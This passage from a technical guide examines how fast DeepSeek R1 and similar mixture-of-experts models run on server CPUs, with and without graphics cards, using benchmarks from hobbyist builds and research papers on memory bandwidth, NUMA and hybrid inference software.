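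Processing the prompt and writing the answer favour different hardware. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, the software developer Simon Willison describes an experiment in which EXO Labs, the company behind the Exo program, used a different machine for each. By his figures, the Mac's M3 Ultra chip does 26 trillion operations a second and reads 819 gigabytes a second from memory, while Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, does 100 trillion operations but reads only 273 gigabytes. EXO Labs had the Spark process the prompt and send the KV cache to the Mac, which wrote the answer. With a small Llama model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the pair was 2.8 times as fast.

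### Why more users add little

A home machine running a dense model could serve several users at nearly the speed it gives one, because it would read each parameter once for all of them. If R1 were a dense model of 37 billion parameters, the machine that reads 400 gigabytes a second could give three users 19 tokens a second each. R1 gains much less because it is a mixture-of-experts model, and the machine has to read other experts for each additional user.

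Erdil's formula for this assumes that the router picks experts at random. With R1's split into a constant core of 17 billion parameters and 654 billion in selectable experts, *b* simultaneous users require:

parameters read = 17 billion + (1 − (31/32)^*b*) × 654 billion

| Users | Read per step | Ceiling per user | Ceiling for all users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 GB | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 32 GB | 12.5 | 25 |
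| 4 | 53 GB | 7.5 | 30 |
| 8 | 92 GB | 4.4 | 35 |
| 16 | 156 GB | 2.6 | 41 |

Sixteen users together get about twice the output of one, each at an eighth of the speed. Wang and colleagues found that adding a second user slowed KTransformers from 22.7 to 13.6 tokens a second per user, a drop of 40 percent, close to the 35 percent predicted in the table. Their own software lost only 22 percent because the graphics card handles one user's attention while the CPU handles the other's experts. Long prompts also cause delays. When KTransformers processed a prompt while writing answers, each token took up to 2.45 times as long.

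Handling several requests at once can even reduce total output if part of the model is on an SSD. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters. A single request ran at 0.44 tokens a second. Total output rose with up to eight simultaneous requests, but with 32 it fell to 0.087 tokens a second because the operating system kept moving pieces of the model in and out of memory.

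Data centres avoid the problem by serving so many users at once that they read all the experts at every step anyway. In an example from Zhao, Deng and colleagues, each device holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. R1 sends each token to one in 32 of its experts, so this takes roughly 1,000 simultaneous tokens. Data-centre GPUs can also do much more arithmetic for each byte they read. *LatentMoE* (2026) puts the threshold for Nvidia's GB200 at 1,250 operations per byte, compared with 20 to 50 for a CPU. A home machine that does 5 trillion operations a second could write at most 68 tokens a second in total, however many people used it.

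### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is a way to get several tokens from one pass through the model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, much as it processes a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it would not have chosen. If each drafted token has a probability *a* of being right, a pass with *k* drafted tokens yields on average:

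1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with an add-on module that drafts one token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues report that in DeepSeek's data centres, the model accepts 80 to 90 percent of the module's drafts and generates 1.8 times as many tokens a second as it does without the module.

Checking a short draft takes a dense model little longer than writing one token, but in a mixture-of-experts model each drafted token brings in more experts, just as another user would. *MoESD* (2025) therefore concludes that speculative decoding doesn't work for such models with few users. The results also depend on how predictable the text is. In *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), drafting three tokens at a time made Mixtral 39 percent faster on code but 54 percent slower on mathematics.

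More recent tests on data-centre GPUs are more favourable. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, tested ten mixture-of-experts models at the AI company Cohere. Many of them, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, gained most with one or very few users. One reason is that neighbouring tokens in a text share 20 to 45 percent of their experts, far more than expected by chance. Another is that the expert calculations took a smaller share of the running time than expected from their size.

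Lan found that speculative decoding usually slowed generation on an Apple M4 Max. The test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafting tokens. Ordinary generation was fastest on 33 of 37 prompts. The median speed was 0.88 times the ordinary speed with one drafted token and 0.52 times with eight.

The overlap between neighbouring tokens did not help because llama.cpp and MLX handle each token's experts separately when they check a short draft. If two tokens need the same expert, the software requests it twice. Lan modified both programs to request each expert only once, but the modified versions read memory more slowly. They saved time only when checking at least six to eight tokens at once, and with some models they never saved time.

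Lan's model is much smaller than R1, and its draft came from a separate model instead of a built-in module, so the result may not carry over to R1. If tokens share no experts, checking one drafted token on R1 requires reading about 55 percent more data and yields an average of 1.8 to 1.9 tokens, a gain of 16 to 22 percent before subtracting drafting time. Software that took advantage of shared experts without losing bandwidth could do somewhat better, but a single user whose machine is limited by memory bandwidth cannot reach the 1.8-fold gain that DeepSeek reports.

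## Server CPUs without a graphics card

The simplest machine that can hold a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 is a server board with every memory slot filled and no graphics card. Hobbyists and reviewers documented most of these builds in early 2025, soon after R1 came out. The machines cost between $2,000 and nearly $40,000, but their speed depends little on their price.

### The documented builds

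Carrigan's machine has a board with two AMD EPYC processors, 24 DDR5 modules of 32 gigabytes each and a 1-terabyte SSD. According to PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot*, the memory accounts for about $3,400 of the $6,000 cost, and the choice of processor isn't critical. Miron says the machine uses less than 400 watts. Carrigan reports a speed of 6 to 8 tokens a second with 8-bit R1, depending on the processors and memory speed. A video supports this figure, but there is no benchmark under stated conditions.

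Digital Spaceport, a site about home servers, built a much cheaper machine from older parts. Its guide, which also circulates in a Chinese repost called *两千刀自家安装Deepseek满血完全版671B人工智能*, gives these prices for January 29, 2025:

| Part | Price |
|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 7702, 64 cores | $650 |
| Board with 16 memory slots (MZ32-AR0) | $500 |
| 512 GB of DDR4-2400 memory | $400 |
| Water cooler | $170 |
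| 850-watt power supply | $80 |
| 1 TB SSD | $75 |
| Frame | $55 |

The parts add up to $1,930. The machine generates 3.5 to 4.25 tokens a second with 4-bit R1, and uses 60 watts when idle and 260 under load. These are also the builder's own figures, but the guide lists the settings, including a context limit of about 16,000 tokens and 62 threads on the 64 cores. Because the memory modules slow down when they get hot, the builder tied four small fans together above them.

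Geerling used Ollama to run 4-bit R1 on a server with a single AmpereOne processor. The run used "a few hundred watts" of power and generated just over 4 tokens a second, a speed that is again self-reported.

The most expensive machine was the slowest. ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* describes a test on a server with two liquid-cooled 192-core EPYC 9965 processors and 24 memory modules of 64 gigabytes each. AMD supplied the hardware and sponsored the article. ServeTheHome estimates that the server costs $35,000 to $40,000, about a tenth as much as a GPU server for models of this size. With Ollama's default settings, R1 generated about 1.4 tokens a second. Doubling the batch size from 512 to 1,024 and limiting the program to 256 threads raised the speed to 1.9 tokens a second, and further changes to the thread count often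 gave 2.0 to 2.1.

The 16-bit copy of R1 was a poor choice for this test because it made the server read twice as much data per token as the 8-bit original and was no more accurate. The $2,000 machine generated text about twice as fast using a 4-bit copy.

The best-documented tests are by a hobbyist called ubergarm, who had limited access to a server with two Intel Xeon 6980P processors in March 2025. Ubergarm got up to 7.8 tokens a second from 4-bit R1 on one processor, using llama.cpp's benchmark with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. The Level1Techs hobbyist got 8.4 tokens a second from 2-bit R1 in the same benchmark, on a 24-core Threadripper Pro, an AMD workstation processor. Both figures are probably higher than an owner would see in daily use, because a reasoning model writes answers much longer than 128 tokens and slows down as the text grows.

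*High-Bandwidth AMD Server Build for Local LLM Inference* describes a machine nearly identical to Carrigan's, with two EPYC 9334 processors, the same 24 modules and the same price of about $6,000. Its anonymous author reports about 10 tokens a second for V3 or R1 with no earlier text in memory, but doesn't specify the quantization.

### Why memory channels matter more than cores

A memory channel is a separate path between the processor and its memory modules. Every channel carries 8 bytes per transfer, so the maximum bandwidth is:

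bandwidth = channels × transfers per second × 8 bytes

DDR5-4800 memory makes 4,800 million transfers a second, or 38.4 gigabytes a second on each channel. Carrigan's 24 channels therefore provide 922 gigabytes a second, while a desktop PC with two channels of the same memory gets 77. The EPYC 7702 in the $2,000 machine has eight channels of DDR4-2400, which provide 154 gigabytes a second. Its 16 modules are installed two to a channel, and the second module on each channel adds capacity but no bandwidth.

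A processor reads its memory more slowly when some of its memory channels are empty. In *HiNa-MoE*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two Intel servers whose processors have eight channels each. A processor read 234 gigabytes a second from its own memory with all eight channels in use, but 158 in the other server, which had only six modules per processor. Carrigan bought 24 modules of 32 gigabytes instead of 12 of 64 to avoid empty channels.

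The table compares each machine's speed with the maximum its memory bandwidth allows. Including its scale factors, llama.cpp's 8-bit format takes 8.5 bits per parameter, so a machine running R1 must read 39 gigabytes per token. The 4-bit file averages 4.82 bits per parameter and requires reading 22 gigabytes per token, while the 16-bit file requires 74. An asterisk marks a bandwidth based on an assumed memory speed, which is DDR5-4800 for Carrigan's machine and the processor's rated speed for the other two.

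| Machine | Bandwidth (GB/s) | R1 version | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Actual speed | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrigan's two EPYCs | 922* | 8-bit | 23 | 6–8 | 26–34% |
| One EPYC 7702 | 154 | 4-bit | 6.9 | 3.5–4.25 | 51–62% |
| One AmpereOne | 333* | 4-bit | 15 | just over 4 | about 27% |
| One Xeon 6980P | 614* | 4-bit | 28 | 7.8 | 28% |
| Two EPYC 9965s, default | over 1,000 | 16-bit | 13.5 | 1.4 | 10% |
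| Two EPYC 9965s, tuned | over 1,000 | 16-bit | 13.5 | 2.0–2.1 | 15–16% |

The cheapest machine uses the largest share of its memory bandwidth. Its single processor can't be the whole explanation, since the AmpereOne and the Xeon also ran on one processor and reached less than 30 percent. Slow memory is easier to keep busy because the time software spends unpacking parameters and coordinating threads matters less when each read takes longer. Carrigan's machine has the highest absolute read speed, between 236 and 314 gigabytes a second, compared with 174 for the Xeon and at most 95 for the EPYC 7702.

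DDR4-3200 would raise the machine's bandwidth by a third and, by the formula, its ceiling from 6.9 to 9.2 tokens a second. A newer processor with the same memory would leave the ceiling unchanged. This suggests that faster memory should not be the lowest-priority upgrade, although the Digital Spaceport guide ranks it last, behind a newer processor and more capacity.

ubergarm's results show directly how little additional cores help generation. The Xeon has 128 cores, and the benchmark ran 4-bit R1 with different numbers of threads:

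| Threads | Prompt processing (tokens/s) | Generation (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 25.4 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 33.8 | 7.3 |
| 86 | 39.2 | 7.8 |
| 128 | 46.8 | 7.2 |

With three times as many threads, the processor processed prompts 84 percent faster but generated text only 22 percent faster, and generation speed peaked at 86 threads. In *DeepSeek Deep Dive R1 at Home!* on the Level1Techs forum, someone who tested two 96-core EPYCs similarly recommends 16 to 32 cores per processor, as long as every memory channel is in use. Buyers who care about long prompts have more reason to pay for cores. Even at 46.8 tokens a second, a 10,000-token prompt takes three and a half minutes to process, and the 24-core Threadripper, at 27.6 tokens a second, would need six.

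Too few cores can still restrict the bandwidth, because AMD puts the cores on several small chips, called chiplets, each with its own link to a central chip that handles memory. Chips and Cheese's *Evaluating Uniform Memory Access Mode on AMD's Turin ft. Verda (formerly DataCrunch.io)* gives the limit for an ordinary link as 64 gigabytes a second at a typical desktop clock speed. The Threadripper's 24 cores are on four chiplets, which together could read at most 256 gigabytes a second. The tester measured 225 to 250, although eight channels of even the slowest common DDR5 would allow 307. Some EPYC models have a double link for each chiplet, and the Level1Techs forum recommends these as good value. Carrigan is right that the number of cores hardly matters, but a buyer should check the number of chiplets and the type of link.

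### Why a second processor adds so little

On a board with two processors, half the memory modules connect to each. A processor can also use the other one's memory, but the data has to cross a link between the two, which is much slower. Engineers call this arrangement NUMA, for non-uniform memory access. The Level1Techs forum and Yang and colleagues measured the difference with standard memory benchmarks, in gigabytes a second for one processor:

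| Server | Own memory | Another processor's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC 9684X | 370 | 156 |
| Two Xeon Gold 6430 | 234 | 95 |
| Four Xeon Gold 6448H | 158 | 32 |
| Two Xeon Max 9462 | 425 | 89 |

The two EPYCs can together read 732 gigabytes a second if each reads only its own memory, but llama.cpp does not arrange this automatically. If the model is spread evenly over both memories, each processor has to read half of its data from the other's memory, at 156 gigabytes a second instead of 370. If it read the two halves one after the other, it would average 2 / (1/370 + 1/156), or 219 gigabytes a second. The pair would then reach 439, only 19 percent more than one processor reading its own memory. Processors can overlap some of their reads, so the actual speed is probably higher, but the slower reads limit the pair to about 620.

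A second processor also makes the threads wait longer for each other. In a January 2026 post on chip designer Arm's developer site, Liu explains that llama.cpp slows down as soon as its threads spread beyond one processor's cores, partly because the signals that synchronize them take much longer to travel between processors. An experimental change that reduced both the waiting and the remote memory reads made a small Llama model generate text up to 55 percent faster on an Arm server. The gain for R1 may differ, but the causes of the slowdown are the same.

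Owners have several ways to reduce the problem.

AMD boards have a BIOS setting called NPS, for nodes per socket. NPS1 gives the operating system a separate region of memory for each processor, while NPS0 gives it a single region and the hardware spreads data across all 24 channels. At NPS1, Linux normally puts data into the memory of whichever processor first uses it, so a poorly written program can load most of the model on one side and leave half the channels idle. Carrigan recommended NPS0, which Miron says doubles the efficiency of the memory. It does not make remote reads faster, and it does not guarantee good performance. Cloud Atlas' *关闭NUMA优化LLaMA推理速度* reports 1.06 tokens a second for 8-bit R1 with NUMA switched off, and 3.4 tokens a second for reading a short prompt.

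Intel's equivalent setting divides each Xeon 6980P into three regions by default. Spreading the model over all three should have tripled the bandwidth, but ubergarm found that generation was only 1.3 times as fast as with one. ubergarm therefore recommends one region per processor and, for early 2025 versions of llama.cpp, using only one of the two processors. Another participant in the discussion, with a different server, also got fewer tokens per second using both processors than using one processor and half as many threads.

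**Pinning threads and memory.** The Linux program numactl restricts a program to chosen cores and a chosen region of memory. When ServeTheHome's reviewers ran R1 on one processor's cores with the other's memory, it generated only about 0.1 tokens a second. A reader commented that careful pinning had made models run more than 20 times as fast on some older EPYC servers, which is plausible only if the default placement was equally bad. ubergarm warns that llama.cpp's "distribute" mode ignores the limits set with numactl and may run threads on cores outside them.

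The anonymous build guide uses the same mode differently, to make good use of both processors. The owner first clears the operating system's file cache, then starts llama.cpp with its threads spread across both processors. Because Linux places data near the thread that first reads it, each part of the model ends up beside the cores that will need it again. The first few answers are slow while this happens. According to the guide, good placement can double the speed, but this is an estimate rather than a documented test result.

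KTransformers can keep a complete copy of the model in each processor's memory, so neither processor has to read across the link between them. On the two EPYC 9684X processors, this would raise the available bandwidth from between 439 and 620 gigabytes a second to 732. It also doubles the memory needed. Two copies of 8-bit R1 take 1.4 terabytes, and even two 4-bit copies would almost fill a 768-gigabyte server. Newer software instead divides each matrix between the processors, which needs no additional memory. Each processor works on its own half, and only the small results cross the link.

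Dividing the model between processors by layers works badly. When ubergarm ran a separate llama.cpp process on each processor and split R1's layers between them, the speed dropped to about 2 tokens a second, probably because one processor mostly waited for the other's results.

Another ServeTheHome reader suggested buying one processor with twelve 96-gigabyte modules, enough for R1 at 8 bits. That avoids NUMA, provided the processor is set up as one region. A second processor still provides more memory slots, and Carrigan's results suggest that it adds some speed. The speed doesn't come close to doubling without software written for two processors.

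### Software that uses matrix instructions

Recent Intel server processors have matrix instructions, called AMX, that do far more arithmetic per step than ordinary instructions. Each core has eight 1,024-byte registers for them, and a single instruction multiplies two of these and adds the result to a third. Prompt processing benefits most because its speed depends on arithmetic. In principle, the two Xeon Gold 6430 processors that Yang and colleagues used can do 134 trillion 16-bit operations a second. On a newer Xeon, ubergarm's best prompt speed amounts to only about 3.5 trillion.

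In ubergarm's test of llama.cpp, switching on AMX raised generation speed by only 4 percent, from 5.43 to 5.63 tokens a second. To gain more, developers have to rewrite the kernels, or routines, that calculate the experts.

Intel engineers did this for SGLang, a free program for serving language models. LMSYS (2025), the organisation behind SGLang, reports that Intel's version ran DeepSeek's models on Xeon 6 processors and produced the first token 6 to 14 times as fast as llama.cpp, and each later token 2 to 4 times as fast. The kernels used 85 percent of the memory bandwidth and divided the work between NUMA regions. These are Intel's own measurements, but the faster generation is credible because llama.cpp left so much bandwidth unused on these processors.

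EPYC processors have no AMX, so AMD offers its own kernels for llama.cpp. AMD claims up to 4.5 times faster prompt processing on one EPYC 9755. The benchmark ran 128 requests at once, each with a 512-token prompt, so a single home user may gain less.

The most detailed account of such kernels is the HiNa-MoE paper, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. The first of the two problems it deals with is that AMX requires one of the two matrices in a special order. Intel's extension for PyTorch and KTransformers rearrange all the experts in advance, after which ordinary GPU software can't use them. Another Intel library, oneDNN, rearranges them again for every calculation, which is slow. HiNa-MoE keeps the experts in their original order and rearranges the data for the tokens, which is tiny by comparison. The program has to copy this data anyway when it collects the tokens for each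 expert, so rearranging it takes almost no extra time.

The second problem is NUMA. HiNa-MoE has Linux distribute the model's memory in 4-kilobyte pages, one to each processor in turn. A page holds 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each. A row of a DeepSeek-V3 expert matrix has either 2,048 numbers, which fill one page, or 7,168, which fill three and a half, so the pattern of pages repeats every two or four rows, respectively. The program can therefore calculate which processor's memory holds each piece. Each processor multiplies only the pieces in its own memory, and the program adds up the partial results. Measurements of memory traffic showed that almost no reads crossed the link between the processors.

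On the 6430 server, the expert calculations reached up to 96 percent of the measured local memory bandwidth. Yang and colleagues tested the kernels on matrix sizes from four models, including DeepSeek-V3. On average, the kernels were 1.73 times as fast as Intel's extension and 1.68 times as fast as KTransformers. With 8-bit numbers, they averaged 2.18 times the speed of KTransformers. The gains were larger on the four-processor server, where remote reads are slowest.

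For complete models the advantage was smaller. Yang and colleagues tested three with 30 to 57 billion parameters, on a machine that also had a graphics card. Generation was on average 1.70 times as fast as with Intel's extension but only 1.22 times as fast as with KTransformers, which already keeps each processor's reads local. DeepSeek-V3 was not among these models. If all of R1's parameter reads reached 96 percent of the 6430 server's bandwidth, the model would generate about 11 tokens a second at 8 bits. That is an upper estimate, since attention and waiting would also take time, but it exceeds Carrigan's speed even though the 6430 server has about half the nominal bandwidth of Carrigan's machine. Better software could therefore speed up existing servers as much as faster memory would.

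### Newer models on the same servers

All of these speeds are for R1 or its close relative V3, and owners' figures for newer models are harder to find and compare. In a July 2026 forum thread, *Has anyone tested performance of deepseek v4 flash on AmpereOne, on CPU* (2026), the owner of an Ampere server asked about DeepSeek's V4 Flash and guessed that running a GLM model would not be feasible. One reply gave a speed of 5 to 6 tokens a second, but for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a machine with a graphics card.

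The R1 results allow a rough estimate of how fast these machines would run other models. With GLM-5.3's 6-bit file, which averages 7.4 bits per parameter, a machine must read about 37 gigabytes per token, slightly less than with R1 at 8 bits. If Carrigan's machine reached the same share of its ceiling as it did with R1, it would write 6 to 9 tokens a second. The $2,000 machine could hold the smaller 4-bit file, which averages 3.9 bits and requires reading about 20 gigabytes per token, compared with 22 for 4-bit R1. It would therefore run at about the same speed as with R1, around 4 tokens a second. Kimi K2 uses fewer parameters per token, and at 4.5 bits Carrigan's machine might write 13 to 17 tokens a second.

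Kimi K3 is less promising. At 2 bits, the processor must read at least 26 gigabytes per token, which would allow 9 to 12 tokens a second on the same assumption. The real speed would probably be lower, because 2-bit files store the parameters used for every token at higher precision and the processor has to do more work to unpack the rest. llama.cpp may also handle a new model's attention less efficiently at first, as it did with R1's.

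## Server CPUs with one or two graphics cards

A graphics card has far too little memory to hold a model the size of R1, but it can take over the work that a CPU does slowly. In hybrid inference, the card handles attention and the other parts of the model that every token uses, while the CPU handles the experts that the router selects. A research system with two AMD processors and two consumer graphics cards generates 21.5 tokens a second with R1 at its original 8 bits, compared with 6 to 8 on Carrigan's machine, which has no graphics card.

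### One token, step by step

R1 and its predecessor V3 have 61 layers, of which 58 contain selectable experts. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, describe how the two kinds of processor share the work in each of these 58 layers:

1. The card calculates attention, using the KV cache in its own memory.
2. The router, which also runs on the card, picks 8 of the layer's 256 experts.
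3. The card sends the CPU the token's current state, a list of 7,168 numbers, and the choice of experts.
4. The CPU reads the eight experts from main memory and calculates their results. Meanwhile, the card calculates the shared expert.
5. The CPU sends its results back, and the card adds them to its own and starts the next layer.

After the last layer, the card calculates which token comes next.

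The experts stay in main memory because the PCIe link between the card and the rest of the computer is slow. *CoX-MoE* (Son, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists its speed as about 32 gigabytes a second, a tenth of the speed at which the CPU in the paper reads main memory. A token's state is 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so the exchanges for all 58 layers total less than 2 megabytes. The experts that a token uses occupy about 11.5 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter. Sending them to the card would take 0.36 seconds per token, limiting the machine to fewer than 3 tokens a second.

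A small card is enough because it holds only the parameters that the model uses for every token. Chen and colleagues put 17 billion of V3's parameters on the card and 654 billion in main memory, the same split that R1's total and active parameter counts imply. At 16 bits, the 17 billion take up 34 gigabytes, which fits on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre card with 40 gigabytes. At 4.5 bits, they take up less than 10 gigabytes and fit on an RTX 4080, a gaming card with 16 gigabytes. The compressed KV cache for a text of 32,000 tokens adds only 2.2 gigabytes.

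The card also raises the bandwidth ceiling, because the CPU no longer has to read the core. If the card and the CPU take turns, the shortest possible time per token is:

time = expert bytes / main-memory bandwidth + core bytes / card bandwidth

If main memory delivers 400 gigabytes a second and the card's memory delivers 1,000, each token of R1 at 4.5 bits takes 29 milliseconds to read the experts from main memory and 10 to read the core from the card. This raises the maximum speed from 19 tokens a second without the card to 26 with it. The gain is modest for short texts but grows with length. After 32,000 tokens, the attention calculations for each new token can take a CPU a tenth of a second, while a modern card needs only a few milliseconds.

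### Why early hobbyist machines gained so little

The Level1Techs hobbyist tried graphics cards in February 2025 and was disappointed. In *DeepSeek Deep Dive R1 at Home!*, two RTX 6000 cards with a combined 96 gigabytes of memory held 23 layers of the 2-bit R1, and the CPU handled the other 38. Both cards were busy less than 15 percent of the time during generation because they had to wait for the CPU. Only one card did any work during prompt processing. The hobbyist concluded that one card probably speeds up prompt processing, that a second helps less than hoped, and that a machine without one may be good enough.

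The problem was that llama.cpp could only assign entire layers to a card at the time, so nearly all the memory on the two cards held experts that any given token didn't use. Moving 23 of the 61 layers to the cards cut the CPU's reading by 38 percent. The constant core makes up about 45 percent of the active parameters. The 2-bit file stores it at 4 to 6 bits per parameter, so it would have needed only 9 to 13 gigabytes. One cheap card holding the core could therefore have sped up generation more than two expensive cards holding whole layers.

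### KTransformers

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI developed KTransformers to make this division fast. Their test server had two 36-core Intel Xeon Platinum 8452Y processors, each reading its own memory at 220 gigabytes a second. The server generated 4.7 tokens a second and processed prompts at 70 tokens a second when it ran 16-bit V3 with an A100 and an older hybrid program, Fiddler.

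Prompt processing was slow because existing software made poor use of AMX, Intel's matrix instructions. In V3's expert layers, the programming library PyTorch reached 5.4 trillion operations a second on one processor, about 7 percent of the theoretical peak, while KTransformers reached 21.3 trillion. KTransformers rearranges the experts in advance to suit AMX and schedules the work so that the processor fetches each block of parameters from main memory only once. Because some experts receive far more of a prompt's tokens than others, it also breaks the calculation into small tasks that cores pick up as they become free, which made prompt processing up to 1.83 times as fast.

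AMX is a bad fit for generation. Its registers hold 16 rows, which a 2,048-token prompt fills easily because each expert gets 64 tokens on average. During generation, each selected expert processes only one token, so most of the register would be unused. KTransformers therefore switches to AVX-512, an older instruction set that processes smaller pieces, whenever an expert has four tokens or fewer.

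Many short delays also slow generation, because the CPU has to start every routine that runs on the card. Fiddler starts more than 7,000 routines for each token. Llama.cpp starts about 3,000, which takes 15 milliseconds at 5 microseconds each. KTransformers records the whole sequence once, including the points where the card sends work to the CPU and waits for the results. The card then replays this recording, which Nvidia calls a CUDA graph, for each new token. This made generation up to 23 percent faster. Dividing each expert between the server's two CPUs, so that neither has to read the other's memory, increased generation speed by up to 63 percent.

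#### Delaying some of the experts

Even then, the CPU was busy only 74 percent of the time and the card 28 percent, because each still had to wait for the other in every layer. Chen and colleagues shorten the wait with a technique called expert deferral. The model adds the results of the highest-scoring experts on time and the rest one layer late, so the CPU can work on the late ones while the card calculates attention. The model can still use the late results because each layer only adds to a running total that passes through the whole model.

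16-bit V3 generated 33 percent more tokens a second with three of the eight experts deferred. The 4-bit version defers six, probably because the CPU finishes each compressed expert sooner, so more of them are needed to keep it busy.

Deferral changes the model's calculations, so it could make the answers worse. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on LiveBench, a collection of tests in subjects such as programming, mathematics and language, and compared it with the effect of skipping the same number of experts. The table gives the change in V3's average score.

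| Experts affected, of 8 | Deferred | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| 4 | +0.2% | −2.3% |
| 6 | −0.5% | −13.3% |
| 8 | −6.7% | −88.7% |

Deferring six experts barely lowered the average score, though the mathematics and reasoning scores each fell by 1.6 percent. Small errors have more time to accumulate in R1's long reasoning than in V3's answers, which are usually fairly short, so an owner who uses deferral with a reasoning model should compare some answers with and without it.

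#### How fast it is

Wang and colleagues give the published speed of KTransformers with 4-bit V3 as about 16 tokens a second, and more than 500 when processing a prompt of 2,048 tokens. They also mention 22 tokens a second for a version with altered routing. This is probably expert deferral, which raised speeds by up to 45 percent, although deferral only delays some of the results and doesn't change the router's choices.

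The improvement in prompt processing matters most to a user. At 500 tokens a second, a 10,000-token prompt takes 20 seconds, while ubergarm's much newer Xeon would need three and a half minutes with llama.cpp and no graphics card. Without deferral, KTransformers generated tokens 1.77 to 1.93 times as fast as llama.cpp on quantized models. The comparison was fair because Chen and colleagues had first modified llama.cpp to put only the experts on the CPU.

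The developers of KTransformers say it runs on hundreds of machines. Its CPU routines can also work inside SGLang, as LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes.

### Streaming the model through the card

Long prompts were still slow. Wang and colleagues put the wait for the first word with KTransformers at about 20 seconds for a prompt of 8,000 tokens, and estimate 40 seconds for 16,000 and 100 seconds for 32,000. They aim to match commercial cloud services, whose standard they take to be 30 seconds to the first word and 20 tokens a second. Three of the five authors are at Tsinghua and two work for Xingyun Integrated Circuits, a chip company, so independent tests of their results would be useful.

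Their server has two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, 24 modules of 48 gigabytes of DDR5-6400 memory, and two RTX 5090 cards with 32 gigabytes each. For a long prompt, it sends every expert to the card. R1's experts take up 654 gigabytes at 8 bits, and the server's PCIe 5.0 link carries about 64 gigabytes a second, so the transfer takes at least 10 seconds, however long the prompt is. That would be far too slow for each token during generation, but over a prompt of 32,000 tokens it comes to a third of a millisecond per token, and the card can calculate while the data arrives.

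Three parts of the program run at the same time. One copies parameters to the card before they are needed, one does the calculations, and one frees the space afterwards. The card has a buffer with room for one layer's experts, which takes up 11.3 gigabytes for V3 and 16.9 for Kimi K2. The program reuses this buffer for every layer because allocating and freeing memory for more than 44,000 separate matrices would take too long. Above roughly 50,000 tokens, calculation takes longer than the transfer and the intermediate results fill the card, so the program shrinks the buffer to hold only two experts.

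With one card, the server processes up to 1,200 tokens a second and finishes a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds. Based on the operation counts for R1 given earlier, the card does about 160 trillion operations a second at that speed, or roughly 40 percent of its rated 8-bit maximum.

The 10-second transfer doesn't speed up short prompts. It limits a 4,000-token prompt to 400 tokens a second, which is slower than KTransformers with AMX. Wang and colleagues use the CPU for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens.

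A second card raises the speed to more than 1,800 tokens a second, and the server can then process 45,000 tokens in 30 seconds. Each card takes half of the prompt and half of the experts. The cards have to exchange data over PCIe because these consumer models have no direct connection. Usually, a card sends a token's state separately to each expert that needs it, and these transfers took up about 31 percent of the time per layer. Wang and colleagues have each card send all its tokens once and add up the results of its own experts before returning them. This roughly halves the traffic, and two cards are 1.64 times as fast as one.

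The second card also helps when several people share the machine. One card can process a new prompt while the other continues an answer, and both use the same copy of the model in main memory. In the worst combination that Wang and colleagues tested, each token of the answer took 1.54 times as long as usual, compared with 2.45 times for KTransformers.

### Generation at the original 8 bits

During generation, the server divides the work as KTransformers does. Unlike KTransformers, it can keep the experts in the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek published them, with no loss from quantization. Wang and colleagues call this native 8-bit inference, but these processors have to convert the parameters to 16-bit before doing the arithmetic.

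The usual conversion widens each number to 32 bits, multiplies it by a scale factor and narrows it to 16 bits, which takes more than 15 instructions. Wang and colleagues convert directly to 16 bits, so twice as many numbers fit into a register, and apply the scale factor once to the sum of each block of 128. The processor converts the numbers only after loading them, so it still reads one byte per parameter from main memory.

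The answers appear to be as good as those of the original models. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 83.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 83.7 in DeepSeek's own results. Kimi K2 scored 80.0 percent, compared with 81.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to slightly different test settings, which is plausible for gaps this small.

The table compares their speeds with those of KTransformers and the Level1Techs machine. ik_llama.cpp is a modified version of llama.cpp with additional quantization formats and faster routines. The bandwidth was measured for the first two machines and is the theoretical maximum for the third.

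| Machine | Main-memory bandwidth | Software | Version of R1 or V3 | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threadripper Pro, no card | 225–250 GB/s | llama.cpp | 2-bit | 8.4 |
| Two Xeon 8452Y, RTX 4080 | 440 GB/s | KTransformers | 4-bit | 16 |
| Two EPYC 9355, RTX 5090s | 1,228 GB/s | ik_llama.cpp | 4-bit | 14 |
| Two EPYC 9355, RTX 5090s | 1,228 GB/s | KTransformers | 4-bit | 22 |
| Two EPYC 9355, RTX 5090s | 1,228 GB/s | Wang and colleagues | 4-bit | 28 |
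| Two EPYC 9355, RTX 5090s | 1,228 GB/s | Wang and colleagues | 8-bit | 21.5 |

llama.cpp was also slower than Wang and colleagues' software at every text length. The software matters as much as the hardware here: ik_llama.cpp on the fast EPYC server wrote fewer tokens a second than KTransformers did on a Xeon server with much slower memory. An owner who reads about 28 tokens a second and then installs the most popular program on the same parts should expect about half of that.

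The new system also slows down less as the text grows. At 128,000 tokens, it still wrote 19 tokens a second with the 4-bit model, while KTransformers fell to around 15. With the 8-bit model, it maintained about 20 tokens a second up to 32,000 tokens. Kimi K2 ran at 22.4 tokens a second on the same machine.

### What to expect from cheaper parts

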